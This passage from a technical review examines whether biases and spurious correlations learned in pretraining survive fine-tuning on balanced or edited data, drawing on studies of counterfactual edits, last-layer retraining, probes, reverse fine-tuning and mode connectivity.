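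They also found that edits helped only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples, and were less useful for a better pretrained model. Edited data raised BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. The edits strengthened one existing bias. People often create a contradiction by adding "not", so negation predicted contradiction better in the edited data than in the original. On test examples where negation was misleading, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6%.

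Variety seems to help. *CORE* (2022) reports that its automatically generated edits, which are more diverse, kept their benefit even when compared with reviews edited by people. Edits can also target particular shortcuts, as in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025). The phrase "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in SNLI's second sentences, always with the label "contradicts", so there is no counterexample to reweight. A language model therefore rewrote the first sentence to change the label and left the phrase in place. Other model calls checked the result, and the pipeline discarded any pair on which the checkers disagreed.

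Román Jaimes fine-tuned a small language model on 14,631 such pairs, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary data that changed with every pass. The model then got both versions right in 81.0% of test pairs, up from 63.5%. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples fell about one point, to 88.4%. The test pairs came from the same pipeline as the training pairs and targeted the same kinds of phrase, so they don't show whether the model would handle other edits.

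### When edits change too much

An image editor is also a pretrained model with its own biases. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that text-guided editors rely on correlations in their training data, so even a small edit can have side effects. According to *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), some fast methods change a person's gender along with the hair colour. If an editor turns a blond woman into a dark-haired man, the new image supports the association between hair colour and gender that it was meant to break.

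Traces of editing can become a spurious feature too. If a developer switches the hair color in a typical sample of CelebA women, 24% of whom are blond, 76% of the edited copies will be blond, and a network could learn to associate the traces with blond hair. Editing equal numbers of blond and non-blond women prevents this. Such traces can be easy to detect. BERT could tell Kaushik and colleagues' original reviews from the rewrites 77.3% of the time.

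Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, measured how much bad edits reduce accuracy. A correct edit changes a spurious feature and keeps the label, for example by putting a water bird on a land background. Alavi fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on bird pictures in which both the background and a watermark predicted the label. Worst-group accuracy was 93.4% with correct background edits, but fell to 63.4% when 5% of the edits also swapped the bird for one of the other class without changing the label. Editing the watermark as well made the network more tolerant of errors. Checking a small sample by hand would catch a faulty type of edit.

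Automatic edits failed on the CelebA hair task. Worst-group accuracy was 42.8%, compared with 44.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, mostly because the attempts to change gender did not pass Alavi's checks. Annotators also rejected about two thirds of Jung and colleagues' gender edits. Hair is much easier to isolate than gender, so a developer with this task should probably edit the hair instead.

### Correcting one spurious feature at a time

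Editing backgrounds or balancing for gender corrects only a model's reliance on that one feature. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied what happens to the remaining spurious features. They pasted city and country cars onto backgrounds and added a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each matched the type of car in 95% of the training images, so both were misleading in only 0.25%.

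They then discarded images to balance the data for the background, the object or both, and trained a ResNet-50. The table gives accuracies calculated from the gaps they report.

| Balanced for | Overall, in training proportions | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Background | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
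| Object | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Both | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |

Balancing the data for the object reduced accuracy from 82.3% to 32.9% on images where only the background was misleading. Li and colleagues conclude that suppressing one shortcut makes a network rely more on another.

Alavi's theory offers a different explanation, which doesn't require the network to rely more on any feature. In a linear model, each feature adds to the score for the right answer or subtracts from it. Suppose the car contributes 3 points, and the background and the object 4 points each. If only the background misleads, the total is 3 − 4 + 4 = 3, and the answer is right. Removing the object's influence lowers the total to −1, so the answer becomes wrong, although the background counts for no more than before. The object's points had offset the background's, which hid the network's reliance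 on the background. If both mislead, removing the object's influence instead raises the total from −5 to −1.

So in this model, correcting one feature can hurt some groups but never lowers worst-group accuracy. Alavi's results on bird pictures fit this. Correcting for the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% in the group where only the watermark was misleading, but it raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Correcting for both features raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. The car results also fit, because the lowest accuracy in each row of the table is higher than the 28.4% without balancing. A developer who tracks only worst-group accuracy could still miss a large loss in another group.

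Some of the damage in the car experiment must come from losing data. Discarding images to balance one feature leaves 10% of them, and balancing both leaves 1%, which would explain the drop in overall accuracy to 71.1%. Li and colleagues got much better results by swapping backgrounds and objects between images, which let them keep all the data. They trained a separate final layer for each kind of swap and combined the outputs. Accuracy was then at least 90.8% in every column.

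### The case against balancing everything

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that it is neither possible nor desirable to balance every feature of language data, even if correcting one feature exposes another. In their example, a training set labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Every word appears once under each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can memorise that "very good" is positive and then misread "not very good".

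To prevent this, the developer would have to balance pairs of words too, then longer combinations. Once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, nothing in the text predicts the label, so the model has nothing left to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky add that many imperfect correlations are useful defaults. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a model should assume so when a text doesn't say otherwise.

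Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument is much weaker against balancing one known feature. Suppose the core feature is the label plus noise with variance 1, and gender matches the label 80% of the time. The best classifier that uses both is right 88.8% of the time overall, but only 62% of the time on counterexamples. The best classifier that ignores gender is right 84.1% of the time on everyone. Balancing therefore discards useful information, which lowers accuracy by 4.7 percentage points on data with the same skew, but it raises accuracy on counterexamples by 22 points. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can reduce some spurious correlations, and they make an exception for social biases, where developers want to avoid defaults based on gender or race.

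Combinations of attributes still matter. In a set with equal numbers of blond and non-blond women and men, most of the young blond people can still be women and most of the old blond people men, so gender predicts hair colour within each age group. Edited pairs avoid this because gender and age are the same within each pair.

Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest fine-tuning on far fewer examples instead of balancing the data ever more carefully, because a model then has less opportunity to pick up correlations from the new data. This worked in the 64-face experiment, but Schwartz and Stanovsky caution that a model may already have learned spurious correlations in pretraining.

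## When does the inherited bias survive balanced data or return under new conditions?

Salman and colleagues tested whether a known bias survives fine-tuning on data that doesn't support it.

### A yellow square

Their most controlled experiment used the yellow square, a cue that ordinary photographs don't contain. They trained one ResNet-18 on ImageNet with the square added to some pictures from the 118 dog classes, and another on the clean version. They then fine-tuned both on other image datasets that had no squares.

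Adding the square to test images turned more correct answers into wrong ones when the source model was trained on dogs with the square than when the source model was clean. The clean model is a necessary control because a square that covers part of an object can confuse any network. The bias persisted after last-layer retraining and, to a lesser degree, after full fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object, all the other architectures tested seemed to resist the square better than ResNet-18 did under full fine-tuning.

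Marking more of the dog pictures with the square made the source model more sensitive to it but had no clear effect on the fine-tuned models. Even a small share of marked pictures was enough for the bias to transfer. This may be because transfer only requires a feature that responds to the square. In last-layer retraining, the new layer starts with random weights, and if no training image has a square, nothing corrects the weight on that feature. The square can then change an answer no matter how rarely it appeared in pretraining.

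When the fine-tuning images also had squares, spread evenly across the classes, full fine-tuning removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer left some of it in place.

### Features that never vary

The other experiments used features that occur naturally in photographs. In one, the source model learned to tell dogs from cats on COCO pictures in which the dogs always appeared with people and the cats did not. A control model learned the same task from pictures without people. The researchers fine-tuned both models on 485 new pictures of cats and 485 of dogs, again without people. The first model remained highly sensitive to people in the test pictures, whether they retrained only its last layer or the whole network.

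As expected from the span argument, nothing in this fine-tuning set would train the network to change its response to people. A developer might still call the set unbiased, since it contains no link between dogs and people. A validation set collected in the same way would not reveal the bias, which would reappear only when someone used the classifier on ordinary family photographs.

In the age experiment on CelebA, the biased source model was trained on faces in which 80% of the old people were men and 80% of the young people were women. Salman and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 5,000 young women and 5,000 old women. The old women made up half of this set and contradicted the association between women and youth. The model still tended to classify men as old, with both last-layer retraining and full fine-tuning.

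All the counterexamples here are women, so counting them isn't enough. As in the linear classifier trained only on women's faces, the gender term and the constant can cancel for women without cancelling for men, and adding more women would not help.

The last of these experiments tested biases that an ImageNet model had picked up from its ordinary training data, rather than planted ones. ImageNet has classes for tennis balls and chain-link fences, and Salman and colleagues confirmed that overlaying a yellow circle or a fence pattern on other pictures made an ImageNet model more likely to predict those classes. They then fine-tuned the model on CIFAR-10, which has neither class. Overlaying the same patterns on CIFAR-10 test images shifted the fine-tuned model's predictions heavily towards particular classes, while a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 showed no such shift. The shift occurred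 even after full fine-tuning on 50,000 images, and Salman and colleagues saw similar effects on datasets of birds, flowers, food and aircraft.

The model inherited a strong response to fences, which fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 then connected to an unrelated class. The original association can't have carried over unchanged, because CIFAR-10 has no "fence" label for the model to choose. Even a developer who knew about the ImageNet bias would have had trouble predicting which CIFAR-10 class it would favour.

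### Do frozen layers explain the disagreement?

Salman and colleagues also fine-tuned the age model on two sets that included men. One had 2,500 men and 2,500 women in each age group, young and old. The other had 1,000 men and 4,000 women in each age group. Gender doesn't predict age in either set, but the model with the biased source remained more sensitive to gender than the control on both.

The paper's main text describes the graph of this result as showing fine-tuning on equal numbers of men and women, but the appendix describes it as showing fine-tuning on the set with 80% women. The conclusion doesn't depend on which description is right, because the appendix reports results for both sets.

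Wang and Russakovsky suggested that the 2022 study found more persistent bias probably because of frozen layers. This explanation fits the yellow square result, since full fine-tuning on balanced data overwrote that bias, but not the age result. In the age task, the bias persisted on both balanced sets after last-layer retraining (shown in the main text's graph) and after full fine-tuning (reported in the appendix). The two studies also differ in many other ways.

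| | Salman and colleagues, age task | Wang and Russakovsky, gender-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
| Pretraining task | Age, with a strong link to gender | Gender |
| New task | Age, on new faces | Another attribute, such as eye bags |
| New images | 10,000 | Mainly 1,024; 16 to about 130,000 in one test |
| Gender and label in the new data | Unrelated | At the natural correlation level or at 80% |
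| Layers trained | Last layer or all | All |
| Training settings | One combination | Best of 20 combinations |
| Measure | Accuracy gap between men and women | FPR difference, with an adjusted threshold |
| Control | Age model trained on balanced faces | Models trained on hats, bangs or chubby faces |

A shortage of data can't explain why the age bias persisted. The age model had 10,000 new faces, more than twice as many as the eye-bag models needed to converge.

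The pretraining tasks may matter more. The model pretrained on age learned to treat gender as evidence of age, so its age features may mix the two. The model pretrained on gender only learned to recognise gender, and the fine-tuning data had to link gender to a label. Balanced data would provide little basis for that link. But Wang and Russakovsky didn't test this, because they ran their sweep of correlation levels on other pretrained models. Their finding that some composition brings the FPR difference close to zero therefore doesn't rule out a lasting difference between a biased source model and its control.

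Short training may also explain the persistence. With batches of 1,024, 20 passes over 10,000 faces is only about 200 updates. In the linear example, balanced data also left part of the inherited weight in place when training stopped early. Wang and Russakovsky chose the learning rate and weight penalty that gave the lowest validation loss, which may have let their networks adapt further. Salman and colleagues used a weight penalty ten times the largest one Wang and Russakovsky tried, but this probably doesn't explain the persistence, because in the linear model a penalty shrinks an inherited weight when the data are balanced.

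The architecture could also contribute, since ResNet-18 was the least resistant to the yellow square. The choice of controls could contribute too, because comparing with an age model trained on balanced faces reveals even a small inherited bias, whereas comparing with the most biased of three other networks can hide one.

The measures are harder to compare because Salman and colleagues give the age results as graphs of accuracy gaps, without a calibrated threshold like the one behind the FPR differences. They also report that changing the mix of men and women in the new data changed which sex the model was more sensitive to. Since a gap in one model can come partly from the new data, the evidence for inheritance is the difference between the two source models.

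A direct test would start from both age models and the gender-trained network with its controls. It would fine-tune each one with frozen and unfrozen layers, on balanced and reversed data, at 1,024 and 10,000 images. Each run would continue until the difference between biased and control models stopped shrinking, with FPR differences and AUC reported throughout. If the difference vanished only when all layers could change, freezing layers would explain why the bias had survived. If it also vanished with frozen layers after enough updates, the earlier runs were too short. If it settled above zero even under full fine-tuning, balanced data wasn't enough, and the runs on reversed data would show how much further the correlation had to shift.

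### When a new last layer is enough

Frozen layers don't always preserve a bias. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) fine-tuned pretrained networks on skewed data in the ordinary way. They then replaced only the last layer, training the new one on held-out examples with equal numbers from each group. The table shows accuracy before and after this retraining.

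| Task | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds and water birds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Blond hair (CelebA) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

This works if the frozen layers represent the core feature well and only the last layer gives it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this on the bird pictures by training a ResNet-50 on a version in which land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water. Worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network could recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background. Its ImageNet pretraining, which covers many kinds of bird, probably helped.

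They also tested networks without pretraining on pictures that had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and the core feature in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label, the networks relied on it completely and worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer could still recover the core feature if it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if the pictures showed cars or trucks, which are much harder to recognise than a 0 or 1. Once 1% of the training pictures were counterexamples, a new last layer worked well for cars and trucks too.

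So a few counterexamples in the earlier training can determine whether balanced data will work later. This may also help explain why last-layer retraining did so much better here than in the age experiment. The hair classifier was pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on all of CelebA's training photographs, whereas the age model was trained on 10,000 faces, apparently without pretraining. The age model's features may therefore have been worse at separating age from gender.

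Retraining only the last layer can change a model only so far, even when its features are good. ImageNet networks tend to judge objects by texture more than by shape. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on pictures whose textures had been replaced, the share of shape-based answers on images where shape and texture conflict rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. A network trained entirely on the retextured pictures reached 81.4%.

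Most of the benefit of last-layer retraining comes from the group balance of the held-out data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte et al., 2025) examined why the method sometimes appeared to work even on skewed data. When the held-out data had the same group balance as the original training data, last-layer retraining did no better than standard training. With better balance, worst-group accuracy rose sharply. The experiments didn't support the initial hypothesis that examples the network had not yet seen led to a better decision boundary. Two methods that seemed not to need group labels were balancing the groups indirectly, one of them by giving more weight to examples that the first network got wrong.

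A small number of counterexamples can also help when the pretrained features are frozen. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier to judge people's age from the features of a frozen CLIP model. Worst-group accuracy rose from 78% to 92% as they raised the share of counterexamples from 0.5% to 5%.

The same approach did much worse on Li and colleagues' 2023 car pictures, where the background and a second object are both misleading cues. A linear classifier on CLIP's features scored 81.2% overall but 38.7% on its worst group. In these features, changing the background moved a picture almost as far as changing the type of car. The average similarity between two pictures of the same class on the same background was 0.630, compared with 0.589 when the background differed and 0.584 when the class differed.

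Mertia and colleagues corrected this without new images or labels for the cues. They looked for pairs of cars from different classes that CLIP represented as very similar. Of the 986 most similar pairs, 94.8% shared a background or an added object, compared with 18.1% of all such pairs. They then learned a linear transformation that moved these similar pairs apart and brought dissimilar cars of the same class together. A linear classifier trained on the transformed features reached 81.2% accuracy on the worst group and 90.6% overall.

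A linear classifier applied after a linear transformation is still linear, apart from a possible rescaling of each picture's features, so CLIP's frozen features must already have contained enough information to separate the cars from both cues. The plain classifier failed because training on skewed data gave it the wrong weights. Removing the cues directly from the features was less successful. One method that deletes directions associated with a written description of each cue left the worst group at 17.7%, even with correct descriptions. Mertia and colleagues suggest that the directions for the two cues overlap, so deleting one leaves part of the other.

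### Medical images

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on skin photographs in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* In their training data, 46% of the benign lesions had a coloured patch next to them and none of the malignant ones did. They pasted patches into some of the malignant images to create the missing group, then retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on a balanced set drawn from 240 images.

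| Lesion | No patch, before | No patch, after | With patch, before | With patch, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 94.3% | 77.7% | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant | 64.4% | 85.8% | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Worst-group accuracy improved, but the patch may not have been the main problem. Before retraining, the network was about as accurate on malignant lesions with a pasted patch as on those without one, so it wasn't treating pasted patches as a sign that a lesion was benign. The original data also had more than seven benign images for every malignant one. Giving the classes equal weight would by itself make the network label more lesions malignant, which fits the rise in one row and the fall in the other. The patches on benign lesions were real and those on malignant lesions were pasted, so the new layer may have learned to tell them apart, which would explain why it did so well on both groups with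 patches.

Le and colleagues also looked at individual features that the new layer still used. Some responded to the lesion in images without a patch, but to the patch in images that had one. A last layer cannot separate the two signals in these mixed features. The evidence comes from activation maps of a few example images, though, and the researchers warn that such maps may be inaccurate.

Full fine-tuning should be able to change mixed features, but it gave inconsistent results in a larger medical study. *SWiFT* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers on skin photographs and chest X-rays, fine-tuned every layer on group-balanced sets of about 3,600 to 15,000 images, and tested the classifiers on data from other sources. It measured equalised odds, which compares true and false positive rates between groups and is zero when both rates match.

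Across 16 combinations of test set, network and patient attribute, the gap fell in six, rose in nine and stayed the same in one. For a ResNet-50, the gap between skin tones rose from 0.113 to 0.141 on one set of skin photographs, and the gap between men and women fell from 0.031 to 0.022 on another. Most of the changes were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Yan and colleagues conclude that balanced data alone can't undo strong spurious correlations that a model has already learned, and suggest that the model may overfit to its earlier, biased features.

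But the skin classifiers may hardly have changed during fine-tuning. Twenty passes over 3,600 images in batches of 128 is fewer than 600 updates, and the learning rate was 0.0001, a tenth of the lowest rate that Wang and Russakovsky tried with the same kind of optimiser. On one test set, the AUC was 0.586 both before and after. An AUC so close to chance also makes any gap between groups hard to interpret. The X-ray classifiers are better evidence, because they had AUCs of about 0.8 to 0.9 and were trained with Adam, which can make larger changes at the same learning rate. Balanced data still changed their gaps very little, although the gaps between men and women started at only 0.01 to 0.04.

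SWiFT, the paper's proposed method, used the same balanced images with a different training procedure. It estimates how much each weight contributes to bias and to accuracy, then mainly changes the weights that matter more for bias. It also adds the gap between groups to the loss. On the two skin-tone test sets, it cut the ResNet-50's gaps from 0.159 to 0.096 and from 0.113 to 0.064, and AUC rose on both. SWiFT therefore used the balanced images to make a correction that ordinary fine-tuning had not made.

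*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) appears to show an even more persistent bias. The paper examines a network that divides each image into patches and combines information from them using components called attention heads. In 123 of 200 chest X-rays, one head concentrated on a corner where hospitals often print text, instead of on the lungs. After full fine-tuning on 200 images, it still did so in 121 of the 123.

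The fine-tuning data contained no planned counterexamples. Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that the printed text reflects which hospital took the image, and therefore how common the disease was there, so nothing in training discouraged the network from using the text. We can't tell from this result whether balanced data would have changed the head's behaviour.

This evidence also concerns where one head attends, not what the classifier predicts. The head already focused on these corners after pretraining on ordinary photographs, before it could have learned any link between the text and a diagnosis. Disabling it in a separate X-ray classifier changed 4.9% of predictions on images with the corner problem and 5.2% on the others. Disabling two more heads as well raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information, but the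 result is equally compatible with the text having little influence on the diagnosis.

One proposed experiment compares fine-tuning on images with and without the text. Removing the text would stop the network from learning a new association, but the feature would then never appear in the fine-tuning data, just as people never appear in the cat and dog pictures. Printing the same text equally often on images with each diagnosis would be a better test of overwriting.

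### Three causes of failure

The experiments in which the bias persisted differ in what the new data and the training allowed to change.

| Cause | Cases | What could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| The feature never varied, or nothing contradicted it | Cats and dogs without people, women-only faces, fences and tennis balls, text on X-rays | Examples that vary the feature independently of the label |
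| The layers could not change | Yellow square spread evenly across classes, with last-layer retraining | Full fine-tuning, or better features from earlier training |
| Balanced data was not enough | Age model fully fine-tuned on balanced faces, some of the medical classifiers | Longer training, a different training procedure, or reversed data |

Some cases have more than one cause. When only the last layer of the age model was retrained on women, the earlier layers were frozen and gender never varied in the training data. Unfreezing the layers did not solve the problem.

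The evidence for the last cause is the weakest. The age model was trained for only about 200 updates, and the skin classifiers were trained at a very low learning rate. None of these experiments continued full fine-tuning on balanced data until the inherited bias stopped shrinking, so they don't show that any of it would have been permanent.

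## Is the association erased or only suppressed?

Even if fine-tuning equalizes a classifier's error rates for men and women, the network may still contain the association it learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning has erased the association if the network would relearn it no faster than a network that never had it. It has only suppressed the association if most of what produced the bias is still in the weights, and some later part of the network cancels it out or doesn't use it.

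A balanced test can't show whether the association is erased or only suppressed, because it measures only the network's answers. In the earlier example, the weight on gender is the product of two weights, one in each of two layers. Suppose these are 1 and 0.01 in one network, and both 0.1 in another. Both networks give gender a total weight of 0.01, so if they also give hair the same total weight, any given face gets the same score from both. If a developer then trains both networks on skewed photographs, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the first step changes the product in proportion to the sum of their squares. That sum is 1.0001 in the first network and 0.02 in the second, so the first network starts to regain its bias about 50 times as fast.

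Researchers have three ways to test for an association that no longer shows in a network's answers. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect the associated feature in the network's internal representations. They can retrain the network briefly on biased data and measure how quickly the old behaviour returns. Or they can mix the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks in varying proportions and check whether the mixtures still work.

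### Reading gender out of a debiased model

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022), Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from online biographies. To balance the number of men and women within each occupation in the training data, they either discarded biographies (subsampling) or repeated them (oversampling). They also tried scrubbing, which deletes first names and words such as "she" and "husband".

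For each occupation, they measured how much more often the classifier recognised women than men, then correlated this gap with the share of women in the occupation. They also trained a probe to predict gender from the representations and scored it by description length, the measure that Lovering and colleagues used for extractability. They report the score as a compression rate, which is higher when gender is easier to extract. They then froze the fine-tuned network and trained a new last layer on the original, skewed biographies.

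| Biographies used for fine-tuning | Compression rate for gender | Correlation after fine-tuning | Correlation with the new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling more than halved the correlation but barely changed how easily the probe could find gender. Most of the correlation came back with the new last layer. Orgad and colleagues conclude that the debiasing was mainly cosmetic.

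The retraining result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the new last layer was trained on skewed data and could have learned the bias from it. The scrubbed model had the lowest compression rate, yet it ended at 0.71, no better than the subsampled model. One measure, which compares how reliable a given prediction is for women and for everyone, barely rebounded. The subsampled model went only from 1.22 to 1.32 on it, compared with 9.70 for the model trained on the original data.

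The probe has a different weakness. It detects gender, whereas the inherited bias is a link between gender and occupation. A RoBERTa with random weights had a compression rate of 5.61, higher than the model fine-tuned on the original biographies, although it had learned nothing about occupations. Presumably enough information about the pronouns in the text survives the random layers for a probe to detect. A probe can also find information that the model does not use in its answers. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) argues that correcting an internal representation is worthwhile only if that representation causally affects the model's later behavior. In the small language model studied there, changing the gender bias of the word representations also changed the bias downstream.

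Orgad and colleagues' second task, working out which person a pronoun refers to, gives better evidence that new data can change the representations. They measured the gap in F-score between sentences that fit gender stereotypes about professions and sentences that contradict them. Adding copies of the training examples with male entities replaced by female ones cut the gap from 6.63 to 2.30 points and the compression rate from 1.98 to 1.50. After they retrained the final classifier on the original data, the gap was 3.67, compared with 6.07 for the model that never saw the copies, so part of the correction survived outside the last layer.

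Correction can also make a feature easier to find. According to Orgad and colleagues, *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) found this for shortcuts in language datasets, and oversampling had the same effect on gender in the biographies.

### Reversing the fine-tuning

If a network relearns an old behaviour much faster than a fresh network learns it, some of the original learning must have survived. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, tested for this with a method they call reverse fine-tuning. They pretrained a small transformer on strings of letters from an artificial grammar, with tasks such as counting how often a given letter occurs. They fine-tuned it only to count the letter b, then retrained it to count the letter a.

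Jain and colleagues varied the share of fine-tuning strings in which b occurred exactly once more than a, using 0%, 50%, 80% or 100%. At 100%, the model could use a shortcut, which was to keep counting a and add one. They also varied the share of pretraining counting examples in which b was the target, using 0.1%, 10% or 30%.

After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, models with more practice at b regained the ability to count a within 100 to 1,000 more steps, even when fine-tuning had made them stop counting a altogether. Models with almost no practice at b took about 3,000 steps. A control model that had learned to count b in pretraining and then had to learn to count a took 4,500 steps, and succeeded only with the higher of two learning rates.

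When b had been rare in pretraining, accuracy at counting a fell quickly during fine-tuning, especially when the shortcut was reliable. Yet a probe could usually still read the number of a's from the network's intermediate layers. When the learning rate was low, disabling just 5 to 15 neurons restored performance on the old task and damaged it on the new one. Jain and colleagues call these neurons a "wrapper" around the old ability. Counting a had remained useful on the skewed data, since the new answer was one step away from the old one.

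A second kind of network had its weights set by hand to count the letter "a", and the letters it attended to could be observed. Its attention moved away from "a" only when the data had no shortcut and the learning rate was high, so removing the correlation helped but wasn't enough with small updates.

Restoring a single constant doesn't always bring a suppressed feature back. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes tiny networks trained to suppress one feature. In a shallow network, restoring one constant raised the AUC for detecting the feature on its own from 0.50 to 0.95. In a network with an extra trainable layer, the same repair raised the AUC only from 0.51 to 0.54, and it had been 0.79 before suppression. A failed repair might mean that the feature is gone, or that the layers around it have changed and the old constant no longer fits.

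Jain and colleagues repeated reverse fine-tuning on models that write children's stories, after first training them to stop writing plot twists. After one version of this training, 12% of a model's stories had a twist, the same share as for a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of training on twists, the share was 56% for the first model and 31% for the control. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably rests on about 16 stories, and the gap between the two models could be four stories. The training loss is firmer evidence. For the models that had seen twists in pretraining, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the controls never reached.

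Neither experiment quite matches the situation of a developer with a biased classifier. In the counting tasks, each prompt named the letter to count, so learning to count b never contradicted the instruction to count a. Counterexamples do contradict the old association, so they might damage it more.

Reverse fine-tuning also needs a target that a fresh model takes some time to learn. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports how quickly a language model relearned a secret string after researchers had edited it out. When trained on the string itself, the edited model produced it again within one to three steps, but the unedited model also took two steps to reach the same threshold. These counts are too small to show whether the edited model recovered the string or quickly learned it anew. Training on other text from the same domain was more informative, because the string did not reappear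 in any of the 50 steps.

### A straight line between two sets of weights

The weights of a network are a long list of numbers, so one can average two networks of the same shape. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights before fine-tuning and $\theta_1$ the weights after it. The mixtures

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_0 + t\,\theta_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

form a straight line between them. If the loss along the line never rises above the corresponding mixture of the losses at the two ends, the networks are linearly connected. A rise above it is a barrier. Because hidden units can trade places without any change in the network's answers, researchers first reorder the units of one network to match the other.

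Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, call two networks mechanistically similar if their performance survives the same changes to the input, such as moving an object to a new background. They conjecture that two networks separated by a barrier are mechanistically dissimilar, prove this for a simple network, and support it with experiments on larger ones.

For these they added a small box to some of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, with its position indicating the class. They then fine-tuned the networks on pictures without boxes. At low and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original and still followed the box. At a high learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network ignored the box. (When every picture in pretraining had a box, a barrier appeared even at a low rate, because the network had learned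 nothing else that it could reuse.)

The table shows accuracy for a ResNet-18 pretrained on pictures of which 60% had boxes, then fine-tuned on 2,500 pictures without them. In the last column, the researchers kept the box but swapped the picture underneath, so a high score means the network relies on the box. Random guessing would score 10%.

| Method | No box | Box in its usual place | Box in a random place | Picture swapped |
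|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

All three would have scored about equally on pictures without boxes. The last method, developed by Lubana and colleagues, adds one term to the loss that pushes the weights behind a barrier and another that makes the average representation of each class the same with and without the box.

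This is good evidence that a mechanism can survive fine-tuning, but not that it can survive fine-tuning on counterexamples. A network can't learn to ignore boxes from pictures without boxes, just as training on the pictures without people couldn't remove a response to people. The new method also used pictures with boxes, which ordinary fine-tuning did not. A fairer comparison would include ordinary fine-tuning on pictures with randomly placed boxes.

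Also, while a barrier is evidence of a changed mechanism, a smooth path doesn't prove that the mechanism is unchanged. The earlier classifiers with weights (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2) disagree about blond men, but every mixture of them perfectly fits the data without counterexamples, so the line between them has no barrier. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions.

Two studies of other tasks support this. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared text classifiers fine-tuned on the same data, including MNLI and QQP. The classifiers fell into clusters with barriers between them, and the clusters performed differently on test sets designed to expose shortcuts. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (Cheng and Amiri, 2026) examined models after unlearning, which tries to remove the influence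 of particular training data. Along one smooth curved path between two such models, the forgetting scores hardly changed, but a measure of how much the model leaks about the removed data swung between −100 and +100, the ends of its scale.

### What happens with more training

Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that suppression comes first and erasure, if it comes at all, takes much longer. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the deleted rules, but for orders of magnitude more steps they still internally represented a deleted rule as equivalent to its surviving synonyms.

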